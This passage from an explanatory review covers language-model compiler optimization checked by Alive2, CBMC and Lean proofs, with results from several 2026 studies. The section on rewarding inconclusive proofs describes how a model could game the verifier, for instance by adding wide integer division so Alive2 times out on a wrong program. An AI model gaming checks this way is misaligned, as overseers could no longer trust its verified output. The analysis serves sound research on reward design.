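The untrained model scored 73.2% on correctness mostly by copying functions unchanged. After training, the share of functions that behaved differently from the originals rose slightly, but only because the model attempted far more changes. Among changed functions that Alive2 could prove correct or incorrect, the error rate fell from about 20% to 6%.

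The inconclusive rate is low partly because Fang and colleagues kept only functions for which Alive2 could prove `instcombine`'s own output correct, and dropped long ones. `instcombine` also makes few changes to loops. Even so, they found a couple of test functions on which Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably because of loops.

The average speedup over unoptimized (`-O0`) code was 2.30×, compared with 2.39× for `instcombine`, counting any output without a proof as unchanged. Fang and colleagues estimated these speedups by adding up LLVM's cost for each instruction on an ARM processor, and did not time any programs. The result also isn't comparable with SuperCoder's 1.46×, because SuperCoder's baseline is `gcc -O3`. The average 17.4% reduction in file size is firmer evidence because it was measured.

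The model's code had a lower estimated cost than `instcombine`'s on 20.1% of functions and a higher one on 22.6%. Using the better version of each function gave a 17% gain over `instcombine` alone. Some of the model's improvements came from removing unnecessary memory accesses or simplifying branches, which other LLVM passes already do, so much of the 17% might disappear in a comparison with the full `-O3` sequence.

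### Regenerating until Alive2 accepts

In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) used Alive2 only after training. They fine-tuned a compiler model from Meta on 2,307 functions from eight C libraries. The model learned from Wyvern, a hand-written optimizer that delays calculating a function's argument until the function needs it. This saves time if the function rarely uses the argument, but otherwise the extra bookkeeping can slow the program down. When the model's rewrite fails to compile or Alive2 rejects it, the model receives the error message and tries again.

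On LLVM's test suite, 19 programs failed at first, and all of them passed after 2 to 9 rounds. Of the 19, 17 had only syntax errors. But the resulting programs were much slower than Wyvern's. The mean running time was 0.218 seconds, compared with 0.110 for Wyvern, and only 9.8% of the benchmarks ran faster. The medians were 0.058 and 0.033 seconds, so a few very slow programs don't explain the gap.

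The model never delayed more arguments than Wyvern did, and usually delayed fewer. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the verifier, Alive2. Alive2 seems unlikely to be the main cause, because it was not used in training and few programs failed the first check. Wyvern had left 73% of the training functions unchanged, which could have taught the model to do the same.

It's also unclear how much of each rewrite Alive2 checked. Code that delays a calculation typically passes a pointer to a function that will do the work later. The 2021 version of Alive2 skipped code with function pointers and did not verify optimizations that span several functions. Singh and colleagues report no changes in behavior, but don't say how many checks were inconclusive.

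### Larger programs

*The New Compiler Stack* describes formally verifying all transformations at scale as a resource-intensive and open problem. Two systems from the second half of 2026 approach it differently.

T-LLM Compiler combines a language-model judge with CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. Like Alive2, such a tool covers every path only up to a chosen loop depth (*The Illusion of Safety*, 2026). *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for T-LLM Compiler. This could be the share of wrong rewrites that were accepted or the share of accepted rewrites that were wrong, but in either case the combined check is far weaker than a proof.

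Ye, Ghai and their coauthors (a different group from the one that re-paired PIE's programs) had an AI agent write the proof along with the faster program. They used Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. For an original function f and a replacement g, the agent must prove

$$\forall x,\ f(x) = g(x).$$

Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step of the proof, then accepts or rejects it. The check runs in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent can't change the original function to make the proof easier. Unlike Alive2, Lean can use induction to cover any number of loop iterations.

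The agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced faster versions, proven equivalent, of 156 of 189 standalone functions. The average speedup was 1.85×, but the median was 1.12×, and 71 functions gained more than 1.25×. The three largest speedups, up to 128,292×, came from replacing repeated addition with a formula. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, so the formula for the sum from 1 to n can't overflow as it can in C.

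In another case, the original function found the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying every choice of elements, which took up to 2ⁿ steps for n elements. The agent replaced it with a function that fills in a table in about n² steps. The new function ran more than 4,000× faster on the benchmark. The proof was the hard part, as it had to connect each table entry to the original recursive search.

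For complete applications, Ye and colleagues first had agents translate C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. Across 17 translated programs, the optimizing agents produced 92 proven rewrites, which sped up the functions themselves by an average of 1.86×. The applications ran only 1.12× faster, because they spent much of their time in other code.

Even after optimization, the applications translated into Lean ran at about 15% of the originals' speed. The proofs only compare Lean code with other Lean code, so they can't catch translation errors. In a larger set of 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed.

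### What lies outside a proof

The proofs in Lean cover functions that calculate a result, but not code that reads files or uses a network. They also assume that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly. Alive2's proofs stop at LLVM IR, so a bug in generating machine code from it could still break the program. They also depend on Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could lead to wrong verdicts. A program could also lose its stack canaries and still be proved equivalent to its C source.

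None of these proofs shows that the new code is faster, so Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) check performance separately in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*. Their system turns an optimization of one piece of code into a general rule, using Alive2 to check that the rule preserves the code's behavior and a performance model to check that it improves performance. It succeeded on 90 of 102 optimizations. A compiler can apply such a rule many times without repeating the proof.

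### Rewarding an inconclusive answer

If a proof is inconclusive when someone uses a trained optimizer, the system can keep the original code. During training, how the system scores inconclusive proofs affects what the model learns. LLM-VeriOpt gives a rewrite a speed reward of 0 if Alive2 can't prove it correct or incorrect, the same as for an incorrect one. This probably did little harm when only 1.5% of answers were inconclusive, but it would penalize many correct optimizations for code like the five C programs.

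Suppose a model can make a small edit that gives a 1.2× speedup and that Alive2 always proves, or a larger correct edit that gives a 3× speedup but that Alive2 proves only 20% of the time. If the reward is the speedup with a proof and 0 without one, the small edit earns 1.2 and the larger one averages 0.6. An unchanged copy earns 1, which is also more than the larger edit. LLM-VeriOpt's speed reward can favor the larger edit instead. With a cap of 3 and an exponent of 2, the larger edit averages 0.2, the small one earns 0.01, and the copy earns 0.

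Treating inconclusive answers as correct would be riskier, because the model could earn reward by writing code that is hard to analyze. For example, it could learn to add a wide integer division to a wrong program so that Alive2 times out. Leaving inconclusive answers out of the update would avoid rewarding them, but it would remove any pressure to write code that Alive2 can check.

Another option is to predict the verdict when the verifier doesn't reach one. *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned models on Alive2's results to do this. A prediction can help a developer decide what to inspect, but if it were used as a training reward, it would be another check that a wrong program could pass.

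A stronger prover would reduce the problem without this risk. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu et al., 2026) presents Trivet, which has a language model search for both a proof that a transformation is correct and a counterexample. Lean checks both, and the first valid answer decides the result. Trivet settled 147 of 148 LLVM transformations, including 10 on which Alive2 timed out. It handles only some kinds of loop, and calling the language model for every sample in a training run would be expensive.

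In LLM-VeriOpt, copies fell from 56.8% to 1.5%, so a prover in the reward doesn't have to lead to copying. The prover may still discourage edits that the model often gets wrong. One test function always returns −159, and `instcombine` reduces it to that constant. The trained model left seven arithmetic instructions in place, and Fang and colleagues suspect that training discouraged it from doing the calculation itself. Ye and colleagues suggest running the same agents with and without a proof requirement, which would show how often the requirement makes them give up a faster program for one that is easier to prove.
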